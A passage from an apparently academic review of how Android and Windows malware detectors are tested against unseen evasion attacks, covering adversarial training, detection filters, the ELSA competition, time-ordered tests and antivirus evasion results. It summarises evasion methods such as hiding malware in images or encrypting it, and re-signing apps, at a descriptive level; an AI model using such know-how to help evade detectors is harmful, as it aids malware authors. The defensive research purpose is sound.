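### 98.49% against 76.02%

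Li and colleagues base their estimate on two ensembles of five networks. One detected an average of 98.49% of altered Android malware across eleven attacks that the team partly knew about. The other scored 76.02% on the unknown AICS attacks.

The two percentages measure different things. The Android test used 800 malicious apps and no benign ones, so a detector that flagged every app would have scored 100%. The AICS ensemble had to sort malware into five types, and its score of 76.02% may be only about seven points better than always guessing the largest type.

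The Android attacks were also mostly ineffective against the ensemble. It detected 97.75% of the 800 apps before they were altered, slightly less than its average under attack. Nine of the eleven attacks made the malware easier to detect, and the other two, which imitate benign apps, made it harder. One of the nine changes features at random, and even an undefended network detected all the apps altered this way.

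The defences also differed. Each Android network had a denoising autoencoder and learned from the whole training set and all the features, whereas the AICS networks had no autoencoders and each learned from 80% of the samples and half of the features. A direct test would be to train one defence on the AICS organisers' own changes and compare it with another trained without them, but the organisers had released only the labels when Li and colleagues wrote their paper.

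### Known and unknown changes on the same apps

The same team's comparison of adversarial training, which uses the manipulation set, with adversarial regularisation, which doesn't, keeps the apps, features and attacks the same throughout. The attacker altered the 800 apps to fool a separate stand-in network. The average detection rates of 96.9% and 69.0% hide large differences between attacks:

| Attack | How it alters the vector | No defence | Manipulation set unknown | Manipulation set known |
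|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | Adds a few influential features | 1.13% | 11.75% | 97.00% |
| BCA | Adds the most influential feature at each step | 0.25% | 49.50% | 100% |
| Ten-fold mimicry | Imitates ten benign apps and keeps the best result | 35.25% | 34.88% | 85.63% |
| BGA | Adds all sufficiently influential features at each step | 0.25% | 71.13% | 100% |
| FGSM | Changes many features in a single step | 4.00% | 95.88% | 97.50% |
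| PGD, maximum norm | Moves all features slightly at each step | 0.25% | 100% | 100% |

Regularisation worked against some attacks because the defender, despite not having the manipulation set, had trained against nearly the same search as those attacks use. The training search moved all the features at once, by about 0.01 per step for 60 steps. The maximum-norm version of PGD (projected gradient descent), a search that repeatedly follows the classifier's gradient, also moves all the features by 0.01 per step, for 100 steps.

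Regularisation failed against the Grosse attack and BCA more likely because of how they choose features than because they make a new kind of change. Both attacks concentrate on a few influential features, which the PGD search used in training seldom does. They only add features, and PGD can add or remove them. Regularisation also gave no protection against mimicry, which copies benign apps instead of following the gradient.

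A defender may also know which manipulations an attacker can use but not how the attacker will choose among them. Li and colleagues adversarially trained a network against a single search method, based on an optimiser called Adam. When the attacker had full access to the trained network, the network detected 95.13% of the samples from a version of PGD that uses the same optimiser, but only 60.75% of those from the Grosse attack and 61.13% of those from BCA, although both attacks used manipulations from the known set.

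The two defences also differed in how far they could change features and which apps they altered. Adversarial training took 100 search steps of 0.02, enough to move a feature from 0 to 1. Regularisation took 60 steps of 0.01, which could move it only about 0.6 of the way. Regularisation also altered benign training apps, which may have made the network less likely to flag apps. The regularised network flagged 0.19% of benign test apps (about 16 false alarms), while the adversarially trained network flagged 1.78% (about 150). Some of the gap in detection may therefore arise because the adversarially trained network was more likely to flag any app. Measuring how much would require comparing the networks at equal false positive rates.

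Gradient masking, which may have caused AME-AT's failure in the KDD contest, may also explain one result for regularisation. The regularised network detected 71.13% of BGA's samples when the attacker used the stand-in, but 91.50% when the attacker had the network itself. An attacker should not do worse with more knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that regularisation had made the gradient useless to BGA without removing the network's weakness.

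All these detection rates come from altered vectors. When the team tested altered apps in an emulator, three of the eight that had worked before the changes stopped running. With so few apps, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 76%. The team made all the altered apps with one attack on the undefended network, so the check doesn't show how often the Grosse attack or BCA breaks apps. An app that still starts may also have lost its malicious function.

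### Training on vectors and testing on real apps

Attacks on feature vectors are convenient for training because they are fast. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues describe such simplified attacks as the conventional way to design and test robust classifiers. Training a detector on altered vectors and then testing it on altered programs can also show whether the simplification leaves it unprepared.

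Bostani, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Level Up with ML Vulnerability Identification*, tried to make the vectors more realistic. Their method uses a large collection of apps to learn which features tend to occur together. Whenever the simulated attacker adds a feature during training, the method also adds the features that tend to accompany it. For instance, an app that calls the function for reading a phone's location usually requests permission to do so.

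*Rethinking the Security of Machine Learning in Malware Detection*, a doctoral thesis (Bostani, 2025), contains the experiment behind a reported 77.9% improvement in robustness against real altered apps. These apps were made with "unknown problem-space transformations", meaning program changes that the defender did not have. The detector was a linear classifier trained on Drebin features from about 122,000 apps. The attack, from Pierazzi and colleagues, uses full knowledge of the detector and inserts code fragments from benign apps into malware.

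Bostani let the attack alter 500 malicious training apps using a random subset of the fragments, then retrained the detector on the altered apps. Bostani also retrained other versions of the detector on vectors altered with or without the learned dependencies, and then tested each version against the attack on 500 malicious apps, first with the same subset of fragments and then with all of them.

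| Altered training examples | Number | Retraining time | Detected, familiar fragments | Detected, all fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real apps | 500 | 30.7 hours | 95.6% | 5.0% |
| Vectors without dependencies | 500 | 3 minutes | 83.2% | 14.8% |
| Vectors with dependencies | 500 | 4 minutes | 94.2% | 20.8% |
| Vectors without dependencies | About 10,000 | 16 minutes | 85.4% | 37.4% |
| Vectors with dependencies | About 10,000 | 26 minutes | 100.0% | 82.9% |

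The 77.9 matches the difference between 82.9% and 5.0%, so it is in percentage points. It compares about 10,000 altered vectors with 500 altered apps. With 500 of each, the difference is 15.8 points, and the other 62.1 points come from using 20 times as many vectors. Being able to use that many is an advantage, because altering 10,000 apps at about 221 seconds each would take nearly 26 days. But the 77.9 points don't measure how much better one altered vector is than one altered app.

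Comparing vectors with and without dependencies is fairer. The dependencies added 6 points with 500 training examples and 45.5 points with 10,000.

The withheld fragments may also not have been entirely unknown. A defender who trains on real apps sees only the features that the chosen fragments add, but the vector method apparently could add any feature on the detector's list, including those that the withheld fragments would add. Using that method is sensible, since defenders know their own features, but it means that Bostani withheld more from the detector trained on real apps than from the others. As in the experiment by McFadden and colleagues, all the withheld changes inserted benign code.

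Another experiment in the thesis is better balanced, because all the defences had the same limit on added features and altered the same share of the training malware. Bostani trained neural networks on vectors altered with PGD and tested them on real apps altered with the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. The results are averages over five runs. On Drebin features, the network detected 51.6% of the altered apps with no defence, 83.4% with ordinary adversarial training, 88.0% with a rival method that uses different limits for different features, and 92.7% with the learned dependencies. On three other feature sets, training with the dependencies beat the rival method by 3 to 17 percentage points, though on one of those sets the network still detected only 28.5% of the altered apps.

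Even in this experiment, the test attack influenced the training. Bostani let the simulated attacker add up to 30 Drebin features because the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues had needed an average of 30 in preliminary tests. A defender who had never seen the attack would not have known to choose 30, so all the detection rates may be somewhat too high for an unseen attack. The choice doesn't obviously favour one defence over another.

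### Filters for altered apps

Defenders can also use the learned dependencies to recognise altered apps, much as contradictory counts could have exposed altered samples in the AICS data. Bostani computed the share of dependencies that each app satisfied and treated apps below 92% as altered. This filter caught 97.5%, 95.2% and 75.4% of the samples from three attacks that ignore dependencies, with false positive rates between 4.3% and 6.9%.

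The filter learns the dependencies without any attack examples, which makes it attractive against unseen attacks. But Bostani chose the 92% threshold after preliminary tests on altered samples, so the defender had some information about such samples. An attack that inserts real code also tends to satisfy more of the dependencies. The features added by the attack from Pierazzi and colleagues satisfied an average of 73.8% of them, compared with 44.6% for the features added by PGD. A realistic attack would probably be harder to catch, then, than the three in the test.

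In 2025, Zhang, Gao and colleagues proposed HagDe, a filter that looks for a different sign of alteration, in *Fighting Fire with Fire*. HagDe makes small changes to every sample in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, then measures how much the loss rises. The loss tends to rise more for altered malware than for other apps, perhaps because many attacks stop soon after the label changes and leave the sample close to the boundary between the classes. The paper evaluates HagDe on 15 combinations of attacks and reports an effectiveness of 88.5% against the AdvDroidZero attack and 90.7% against the BagAmmo attack.

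Those rates would be good evidence about unseen attacks if the team set HagDe's threshold without samples from the attack being tested. An attacker who knows about the filter might defeat it by moving the sample further from the boundary.

### Re-testing published defences with a new attack

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi measured how much an attacker's knowledge of such a filter matters. They tested seven published defences and an undefended network on Drebin features from a collection of 23,196 Android apps. Their attack, σ-binary, tries to fool the detector while changing as few features as possible. The defences' designers could not have trained against it because it did not exist yet.

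The table shows evasion rates for the undefended network and five of the defences. AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA use adversarial training, DNN+ and ICNN add a filter for altered samples, and PAD-SMA does both. Samples that a filter marks as suspicious count as detected. In the last three columns, the attacker knows everything about the defence.

| Defence | Benign apps flagged | Attacker unaware of filter | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit |
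|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13% | – | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |
| AT-rFGSM | 6.45% | – | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% |
| AT-MaxMA | 9.61% | – | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% |
| DNN+ | 6.22% | 61.37% | 97.45% | 100% | 100% |
| ICNN | 10.63% | 97.91% | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |
| PAD-SMA | 10.43% | 3.32% | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% |

The attack on PAD-SMA succeeded 3.32% of the time when the attacker did not know about the filter and 94.56% when the attacker did. Because the attack was new to the defence in both cases, novelty alone does not explain PAD-SMA's failure. The 94.56% measures how PAD-SMA fares against an adaptive attack.

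Results also depend on the strength of the attacks. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also ran older attacks with up to 10,000 steps, settings tuned to each defence and a better rounding method. Against PAD-SMA, one version of PGD succeeded 79.90% of the time and a mimicry attack 67.20%, whereas every attack in the earlier evaluation succeeded less than 16.55% of the time. If the two evaluations are otherwise comparable, at least 63 percentage points of the increase came from running older methods more effectively, and σ-binary added about 15 more.

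The ranking of the defences also depends on how much the attacker may change. AT-MaxMA resisted attacks best when the attacker could make up to 10 or 50 changes, and PAD-SMA was slightly better when there was no limit. Both flagged about 10% of benign apps, three times as many as the undefended network, so they may resist attacks partly because they flag more apps in general. Still, the three defences that used adversarial training did much better than the filters alone when the attacker could change only a few features. McFadden and colleagues similarly call adversarial training one of the few defences that have consistently been robust in experiments.

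Jafari and Shameli-Sendi altered only vectors, and their results are most useful as a worst case. They show that a determined attacker with full knowledge could probably defeat all of these defences. The experiments didn't measure how much better the defences would have done if their designers had known about σ-binary.

### Designing a withheld-attack experiment

To measure the value of knowing an attack, an experiment should test with the same attack and vary the training. For an attack $k$, the quantity of interest is

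$$\Delta_k = e_k(\text{trained without } k) - e_k(\text{trained with } k)$$

where $e_k$ is the attack's evasion rate. Many studies instead train one detector and compare its results on a familiar attack and a new one, which mixes the novelty of the attack with its strength.

In experiments by McFadden and colleagues, switching the attack from APG to REPLICANT raised the evasion rate against APG-trained detectors by 26.8 points. $\Delta_k$ for REPLICANT is larger, at 62.4 − 9.9 = 52.5 points, because detectors trained on REPLICANT missed so few of its samples. For APG, $\Delta_k$ is 16.3 − 35.6 = −19.3 points, which means that detectors trained on REPLICANT, the stronger attack, missed fewer APG samples than detectors trained on APG itself.

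Both versions should use the same data, model and number of altered training examples, and each detector's threshold should give the same false positive rate on unaltered benign programs. If Bostani had reported only the results for 500 apps and 10,000 vectors, readers could not have separated the effect of more examples from the effect of better ones.

Experimenters also need to withhold a whole family of related attacks at a time. The results for regularisation suggest that maximum-norm PGD is barely a new attack for a detector trained against the Adam version of PGD. A reasonable grouping would put searches that change many features at once in one family, searches that pick out a few features in another, and mimicry in a third. Attacks that remove features could form a family of their own, since a new kind of change may be harder to handle than a new search method.

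To compare $\Delta_k$ between families, experimenters should use equally strong attacks. One way is to adjust the limits on changes and computing time until each attack fools a reference detector equally often, say half the time. The reference detector should not have trained against any of the attacks. An undefended network is suitable only if the limits are low enough. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, several attacks fooled the undefended network more than 99% of the time, so their success rates could not show which was stronger. Results at several limits, such as those of Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, are more informative than a single rate.

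Giving the attacker extra options raises a similar problem. With access to all the fragments, Bostani's attack became both less familiar to the detector and more powerful. A detector trained on real apps with all the fragments would have shown how much of the drop from 95.6% to 5.0% came from the extra power. McFadden and colleagues found a similar collapse when they withheld half of the changes from training. Novelty probably explains most of the rise in attack success in their experiment, because their detectors that presumably trained with the full set resisted REPLICANT well.

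The experimenter must also not use the withheld attack to choose settings, including the size of simulated changes, when to stop training and the threshold of any filter. If the defender needs altered samples to make these choices, they should come from another attack family that is used for neither training nor the final test. With five families, an experimenter could use three for training, one for tuning and one for testing, and there are 20 ways to assign them.

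At the speeds in Bostani's table, 20 rounds of retraining would take about nine hours with 10,000 vectors per round, or nearly 26 days with 500 real apps per round. A practical compromise is to train on vectors and alter and run real programs, which is slower, only for the final test. That test should include a few hundred programs, since ten are too few for a useful estimate of how often the changes break them.

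Even a well-designed experiment can withhold only attacks that already exist. Five families would give five values of $\Delta_k$, a small and probably unrepresentative sample for predicting how well a detector will perform on a new family.

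## Public benchmarks and tests on malware that appeared later

Researchers can also test a detector against unseen attacks by using malware that appeared after its training data, since malware authors keep making changes that no experimenter planned. The 2025 Robust Android Malware Detection Competition included such a test alongside two staged attacks. The competition was part of SaTML, a conference on trustworthy machine learning, and used a benchmark from ELSA (European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI), an EU-funded project. The organisers, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, wrote in *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition* that they wanted to compare detectors "in a realistic setting".

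### Three tracks, and how blind they were

Every entrant trained on the same 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, with nine benign apps for each malicious one. The test apps date from January 2020 to June 2022.

Track 1 is a feature-space test. The organisers' code changes up to 25, 50 or 100 Drebin features in each of 1,250 malicious apps, and the detector that catches the most apps at the 100-feature limit wins. Track 2 alters the app files themselves, and detectors may use any features extracted without running the app. In both tracks, the attack repeatedly creates altered versions and uses the detector's scores to select the least malicious-looking ones for further changes. To qualify, a detector must flag no more than 1% of 5,000 benign apps. Track 3 leaves the apps unaltered and measures how well detectors maintain their F1 scores over four successive test periods.

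Neither of ELSA's first two tracks was blind. Under the published rules, entrants ran the attack code on their own detectors and submitted the results. They knew the attack and its limits, and they knew the labels because one test set was all benign and the other all malicious. They could also run the whole test as often as they liked before submitting.

Track 3 came closer, because entrants received the test apps without labels and the malware's real developers had made the changes in it. However, the organisers had taken the labels from VirusTotal, where anyone could have looked them up. They counted an app as benign if no antivirus engine flagged it and as malicious if at least ten did. The rules allowed training only on the supplied data and required code that reproduced the results, so there is no particular reason to suspect cheating, but the labels were secret only if entrants followed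 the rules.

### How DeepTrust decides

The winner of Track 1 was DeepTrust, which Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, describe as a sequence of classifiers. It has two neural networks and works in steps:

1. The first network, which the team trained intensively on altered vectors, scores the app. If the score is at least 0.78, DeepTrust flags the app.
2. Otherwise the second network, which had milder adversarial training and raises fewer false alarms, scores the app. If this score is at least 0.5, DeepTrust flags the app.
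3. If neither network has flagged the app, an anomaly detector compares the second network's internal representation of it with those of benign apps. Apps that look typical pass as benign. For the rest, the first network's score decides after all, with a threshold of 0.5.

(The paper does not spell out which result of the anomaly check means "typical", but the design makes little sense the other way round.)

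The first network was also trained on softened labels, which discourages extreme confidence. Each was the average of the true label and a random forest's estimate, so a malicious app that the forest scored at 0.8 got a label of 0.9 instead of 1.

An altered app must get past both networks at once to evade DeepTrust. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that this is hard when the networks represent apps very differently, and that averaging the networks' scores would let an attacker focus on lowering a single score. In one experiment, an adversarially trained network caught 31.4% of malware altered with 25 changes. Putting it in sequence with an undefended network raised this to 40.1%, while averaging the two lowered it to 21.3%. But the sequence also flagged the most benign apps (1.66%) and the average the fewest (0.52%), so part of the difference may come from how readily each version flags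 any app. In another pairing, the sequence flagged fewer benign apps than the single network. It caught slightly less malware than that network after 25 changes but more after 50, which suggests that the sequence itself helps somewhat.

The sequence may also interfere with the benchmark's attack without making evasion much harder. Suppose the first network scores an altered app 0.80 and the second scores it 0.95. DeepTrust reports 0.80. If the next change lowers the first network's score to 0.77, the reported score jumps to 0.95, and an attack that selects for low scores is likely to discard the change even though it was real progress toward evasion. This would resemble the gradient masking that may explain AME-AT's results in the KDD contest. Only an adaptive attack on DeepTrust could show how much of its robustness would remain.

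### What the 266% measures

The table gives the share of malware each detector caught, except in the last column, which gives the Track 3 score (F1 averaged over time, with a maximum of 1). Drebin and SecSVM were the organisers' baselines. SecSVM is a version of Drebin that spreads its weight over more features, so an attacker has to change more of them. SVM-CB limits the weight of features whose meaning shifts over time, and C-PCT is a network that learns from data in chronological order.

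| Detector | Benign apps flagged | Unaltered | Track 1, 25 changes | Track 1, 50 changes | Track 1, 100 changes | Track 2 | Track 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.32% | 43.28% | 33.84% | 19.92% | 77.68% (unofficial) | 0.7819 |
| SecSVM | 0.44% | 75.36% | 14.96% | 10.64% | 5.44% | 11.68% | 0.7705 |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.36% | 4.16% | 3.28% | 2.32% | 4.88% | 0.7597 |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.60% | 4.56% | 1.20% | 0.24% | 35.84% | 0.6155 |
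| Drebin | 0.36% | 77.28% | 0.48% | 0.08% | 0.00% | 3.76% | 0.7927 |
| Drebin, fewer features | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.6873 |

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report that DeepTrust outperformed the next-best competitor by up to 266% under feature-space attack. This figure comes from the column for 100 changes:

$$\frac{19.92 - 5.44}{5.44} \approx 2.66$$

DeepTrust caught 249 of the 1,250 altered apps and SecSVM caught 68, a difference of 14.5 percentage points. DeepTrust's relative lead was smaller with fewer changes, at 189% for 25 changes and 218% for 50. The "next-best competitor" was one of the organisers' own baselines. Organisers had also co-written the papers behind SVM-CB and C-PCT, which narrowed the field further.

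DeepTrust still missed four out of five apps with 100 changes, although its developers could rehearse for exactly this test. They chose the settings for adversarial training by maximising

$$J = \max\left(0, \frac{\text{TNR} - 0.95}{0.05}\right) \times \left(\text{TPR}_0 \times \text{TPR}_{25} \times \text{TPR}_{50} \times \text{TPR}_{100}\right)^{1/4}$$

where TNR is the share of benign apps that the network passes and each TPR is the share of malware it catches after that many changes. The first factor is zero for any network that flags more than 5% of benign apps. The second is a geometric mean, which punishes a network for failing badly at any one level. The team used held-out training apps for this, but the levels are the benchmark's own, and the notation suggests that the attack was too. The 19.92% is therefore a result against a known attack.

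DeepTrust also came close to the 1% limit on false alarms. It flagged 49 of the 5,000 benign apps, and 51 would have disqualified it. SecSVM flagged 22 and would have caught more malware with a lower threshold. Because entrants had these 5,000 apps in advance, a detector that barely stays within the limit on them may exceed it on other apps.

DeepTrust scored 77.68% in Track 2, 117% higher than C-PCT's 35.84%. The paper's results section gives this increase correctly, but its introduction gives it as 217%. DeepTrust wasn't an official entrant in this track, so the only source for its score is its developers' own run. The attack reduced the number of apps DeepTrust caught only from 979 to 971, but it nearly eliminated Drebin's detections. The changes available in Track 2 may have been too weak to fool both of DeepTrust's networks, or the attack may have got stuck in the way described above.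 The other detectors also ranked differently in the two tracks. C-PCT caught three apps after 100 changes in Track 1, fewer than any detector except Drebin, but had the best official score in Track 2.

The altered apps in Track 2 may not all have worked. The organisers' code keeps only changes that let the app build without errors, but an app that builds may not behave like the original. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) tested this for several earlier attacks, including the one by Pierazzi and colleagues that Bostani used, by running altered and original apps on a phone and comparing their behaviour. With that attack's published code, only 4 of 100 apps built, and none of those ran properly. After two repairs to the code, all the apps in the test ran, but at least a quarter no longer behaved like the originals. The gap between vectors and working programs on Android may therefore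 be wider than Pierazzi and colleagues' own results suggested.

Scano and colleagues, who include two of the competition's organisers, also tried a new attack on 100 of the benchmark's malicious apps. It evaded both Drebin and SecSVM about 95% of the time. The Track 2 attack, which was allowed fewer changes, had evaded SecSVM on about 85% of the malware that SecSVM originally caught. Scano and colleagues did not test DeepTrust, and nobody else seems to have published a test of it against an attack from outside the benchmark. ELSA planned periodic rounds, with newer apps each time in Track 3, but results from a later round don't appear to be available.

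A public attack has an advantage over the secret ones in the AICS challenge because anyone can run it on a new detector and compare the score with earlier scores. But developers can also train detectors against it, so scores will tend to rise whether or not detectors get better at handling other attacks.

### Training on the past and testing on the future

Drebin detected no malware after 100 changes in Track 1, but it came first in Track 3, ahead of SVM-CB, which was designed to withstand change over time. Resisting a staged attack is evidently different from detecting later malware accurately.

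Track 3 takes its scoring from *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018). Researchers had often split their apps into training and test sets at random, so a detector could train on apps from 2016 and be tested on apps from 2014. Such a detector has already seen later versions of the malware it is supposed to discover. *TESSERACT* requires every training app to be older than every test app. It also requires benign and malicious apps to come from the same period, since otherwise a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones. The third requirement is a realistic share of malware in the test set. Its dataset contained 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of the total.

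To summarise performance over $N$ test periods, they proposed the area under time:

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \frac{f_k + f_{k+1}}{2}$$

where $f_k$ is the F1 score (or another measure) in period $k$. With four periods, the first and last each count half as much as the two in the middle. The four periods in Track 3 also seem to overlap. The organisers collected 12,500 apps per half-year, but each test set has 25,000, which fits if each covers two half-years and shares one with the next. The scores for neighbouring periods are then partly the same measurement, and an average like this can hide a sharp fall at the end.

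Much longer gaps between training and testing have since become possible. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, trained detectors on those from 2013 and 2014, and tested them on later years. These are the averages for LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees:

| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged |
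|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014, held out | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The share of malware missed is the clearest of these measures, because the data contain relatively little malware for some of the later years, which by itself lowers F1. The detector increasingly classified everything as benign, as one would expect if the features it had learned to associate with malware were disappearing. Its false alarm rate did not rise. F1 declined very unevenly, varying by nearly 30 points between years.

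Results like these depend on the dataset as well as the detector. Haque and colleagues ran the same kind of test on an older collection called API Graph. After training on apps from 2012, F1 fell only from 86% on apps from 2013 to 68% on apps from 2015 to 2018. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, also found "striking discrepancies" between two Android datasets that cover the same period. Putting the apps in chronological order removes one source of error, but the choice of apps can affect the results as much.

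None of these tests can measure how much of the loss is due to evasion. Haque and colleagues mention SoumniBot, a trojan that disguises its manifest (the file in which an app declares its components and permissions) to avoid detection. This is a real evasion attack, not one staged for a test. But malware also changes because Android adds and retires functions, developers switch to other libraries, or criminals find a more profitable kind of fraud. Any of these changes can make old features disappear. A time-ordered test shows what a detector would have missed without updates, whatever the cause.

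Defenders also rarely leave a detector without updates for ten years. In *A Comparative Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Android Malware Detection*, Manca, Minnei and colleagues (2025) found that labelling a well-chosen 10% of the new apps kept detection close to that of full retraining. However, *TESSERACT* (2024), the later version of Pendlebury and colleagues' work, reports that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining.

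Age and evasion can also act together. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) argues that most tests of evasion attacks assume the data stay the same over time, and that researchers have paid too little attention to how drift affects a detector's vulnerability to them. The first two ELSA tracks contain both effects because their malware is newer than the training data, and DeepTrust missed 22% of that malware before any attack.

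### Malware that every scanner missed at first

EMBER2024 includes a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that antivirus products initially missed. Every day from late September 2023 to mid-December 2024, Joyce and colleagues listed files new to VirusTotal and saved the verdicts of its roughly 70 antivirus products within 24 hours. They checked the same files again at least 90 days later. A malicious file was eligible for the set if no product flagged it at first but at least five unrelated products did later.

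Joyce and colleagues tested their classifier on these files together with the benign files from the ordinary test set. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.5722, compared with 0.9971 on the ordinary test set. Much of this drop may be arithmetic. The ordinary test set has one malicious file for each benign one, while here there are 48 benign files for each malicious one. At a false positive rate of 1%, the 303,000 benign files produce 3,030 false alarms. Even a classifier that caught every challenge file would then have a precision of only

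$$\frac{6{,}315}{6{,}315 + 3{,}030} \approx 68\%$$

On the ordinary test set, precision at the same false positive rate is 99%.

The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on this ratio. It is the probability that the classifier gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random benign one. It falls from 0.9969 on the ordinary test set to 0.9542 on the challenge set, so the classifier puts such a pair in the wrong order 4.6% of the time instead of 0.3%, or about 15 times as often. Joyce and colleagues regard this measure as misleading for such an unbalanced set, and it does give weight to thresholds that nobody would use. The share of challenge files caught at a false positive rate of 1% would be easier to interpret, but they give that figure only for the ordinary test set.

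The files in the challenge set, which all the products missed, are harder for this classifier than files from new malware families. The classifier scored 0.8992 on the 2,709 files from families absent from training, much better than on the challenge set, although those files were rarer still among the same benign files. The ratio of malicious to benign files therefore can't explain the lower score on the challenge set.

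The classifier's score on these files is partly a result of how they were selected. Joyce and colleagues picked files that antivirus products had missed at first, and their classifier had learned from labels that came from the same products. The score is therefore a poor measure of how often malware in general would get past the classifier. The selection also leaves out the most successful malware. The method would have treated a malicious file as benign if no product flagged it even at the second check, and it excluded files with only one to four detections as too uncertain.

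The challenge set isn't a test on later malware, either. Its files come from all 64 weeks of collection, and the first 52 weeks also supplied the training data, so the classifier could have trained on files newer than some it was tested on. Joyce and colleagues removed near-copies of a challenge file from the training data only if they dated from the same week as that file, so near-copies from other weeks may have remained. Nobody knows why the products missed each file. Some malware authors probably disguised their files, while other files may have been too new or too rare to have a signature.

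### Antivirus products and changes their makers did not expect

Researchers can also alter known malware and submit it to commercial products, whose makers don't know in advance what will be submitted. In *Challenging Antivirus against Elusive Android Malware over Time*, Dell’Orco, Valeriani and colleagues (2025) made four altered versions of each of 140 malicious Android apps from 2011 to 2024. One version scrambled the app's code. The other three hid the malware inside a harmless guessing game by compressing it, encrypting it or concealing it in images. In December 2024 they had 79 antivirus engines on VirusTotal check all the files, and repeated the check every two days. With 140 apps and 79 engines, each type of alteration could get at most 11,060 detections.

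| Version | First day | After 2 days | After 8 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,464 | 4,464 | 4,464 |
| Scrambled code | 2,018 | 2,655 | 2,672 |
| Compressed | 642 | 1,949 | 2,032 |
| Encrypted | 521 | 770 | 818 |
| Concealed in images | 357 | 660 | 694 |

Only the first column comes close to a blind test. On that day, hiding the malware in images removed 92% of detections, although the team had chosen malware that more than 15 engines already recognised. Most of the recovery happened within two days, presumably because antivirus companies had received the uploaded files. An older study by Zheng, Lee and Lui, which Dell'Orco and colleagues cite, found the same pattern over a longer period, with detection of scrambled malware rising from 54% to 90% in four months.

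The recovery overstates how much the engines improved at detecting the hidden malware. When the team submitted the guessing game without any malware in it, four engines flagged it. Two of them stopped after the team signed the game with a new certificate, and an unrelated harmless app came under suspicion when it carried the old one. These engines had learned to recognise the game or its signature instead of the hidden malware. One of the four, ESET, had flagged every file with hidden malware from the start. If the other three began flagging all 140 files of each kind, they would add 420 detections for each kind, more than the increase for encrypted malware (297) or malware concealed in images (337). That would not account for the much larger increase for compressed malware, which some engines can unpack.

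Even the first-day test was not fully blind. For most of the encrypted and concealed files, ESET's verdict referred to the code that loads the hidden malware. The team had described this loader in earlier work, and says ESET would flag it even when it carried a harmless app. ESET alone made 140 of the 357 first-day detections of malware concealed in images.

Scano and colleagues included a useful control when they tested their attack on VirusTotal. On average, 27% of the engines detected the original apps and 13% detected the altered ones. But signing the original apps with a new certificate, without changing their code, lowered detection to 22%. More than a third of the drop was therefore unrelated to the attack's changes to the code.

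Professional testers work with the products themselves. MRG Effitas' *Android 360 Degree Assessment Programme* (2025) uses malware in circulation along with samples the tester builds, which the products' makers presumably haven't seen. But a product can receive an update or consult its maker's servers during such a test, so a good result may mean that the company reacted quickly. To find out what a product could do before its maker knew anything about an attack, a tester would have to freeze its updates, cut it off from those servers and run it on later malware. The result would probably understate the protection customers get, because their products are normally online.

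## Guarantees that do not depend on knowing the attack

Every test described so far tries a limited number of attacks, and an untried attack might still succeed. A mathematical proof can cover untried attacks, provided that they stay within a stated manipulation set, by putting a bound on the worst result that any change in the set could cause. The bound holds however an attacker finds the change.

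### The best-informed attacker sets the limit

The argument that Li and colleagues used in the AICS 2019 challenge, that an attacker with little knowledge can do no more damage than one with full knowledge, has a simple form. If both choose from the same set of changes $S$, then for any change $\hat\delta$ in that set

$$L(x+\hat\delta, y) \le \max_{\delta \in S} L(x+\delta, y)$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss. Li and colleagues take $S$ to be all changes of size up to $\epsilon$ and derive a limit from the gradient:

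$$\left| L(x+\hat\delta, y) - L(x,y) \right| = \left| \int_0^1 \nabla L(x + t\hat\delta, y)^\top \hat\delta \, dt \right| \le \epsilon \sup_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \|\nabla L(x+\delta,y)\|_*$$

The integral adds up the slope of the loss along the straight line from the original vector to the altered one. That line stays within distance $\epsilon$ of the original vector, so the loss can't change by more than $\epsilon$ times the steepest slope within that distance. Unlike the approximation behind their training method, this bound also holds for large changes.

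The argument fails if the two attackers have different manipulation sets. In the toy example with five features, the defender had prepared only for additions, and the attacker removed a feature. Defining the set by the size of the change would include removals, but $\epsilon$ would then have to be large enough to cover changes such as those in the AICS data, where one inserted call can change nine columns.

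The argument also needs the true maximum, which a search may not find. The gradient search that Li and colleagues use doesn't measure how far its result falls short. The shortfall can be large. In the 2019 Robust Malware Detection Challenge, GRAMS evaded AME-AT far more often without access to it than the known attacks did with full access. This didn't violate the inequality, because the known attacks had not found the worst change. Certified defences avoid this problem by calculating a limit on the worst case instead of searching for it.

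### Networks that additions cannot fool

The simplest such calculation applies to networks without negative weights. A network with one hidden layer computes

$$h = \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad f(x) = v^\top h + c$$

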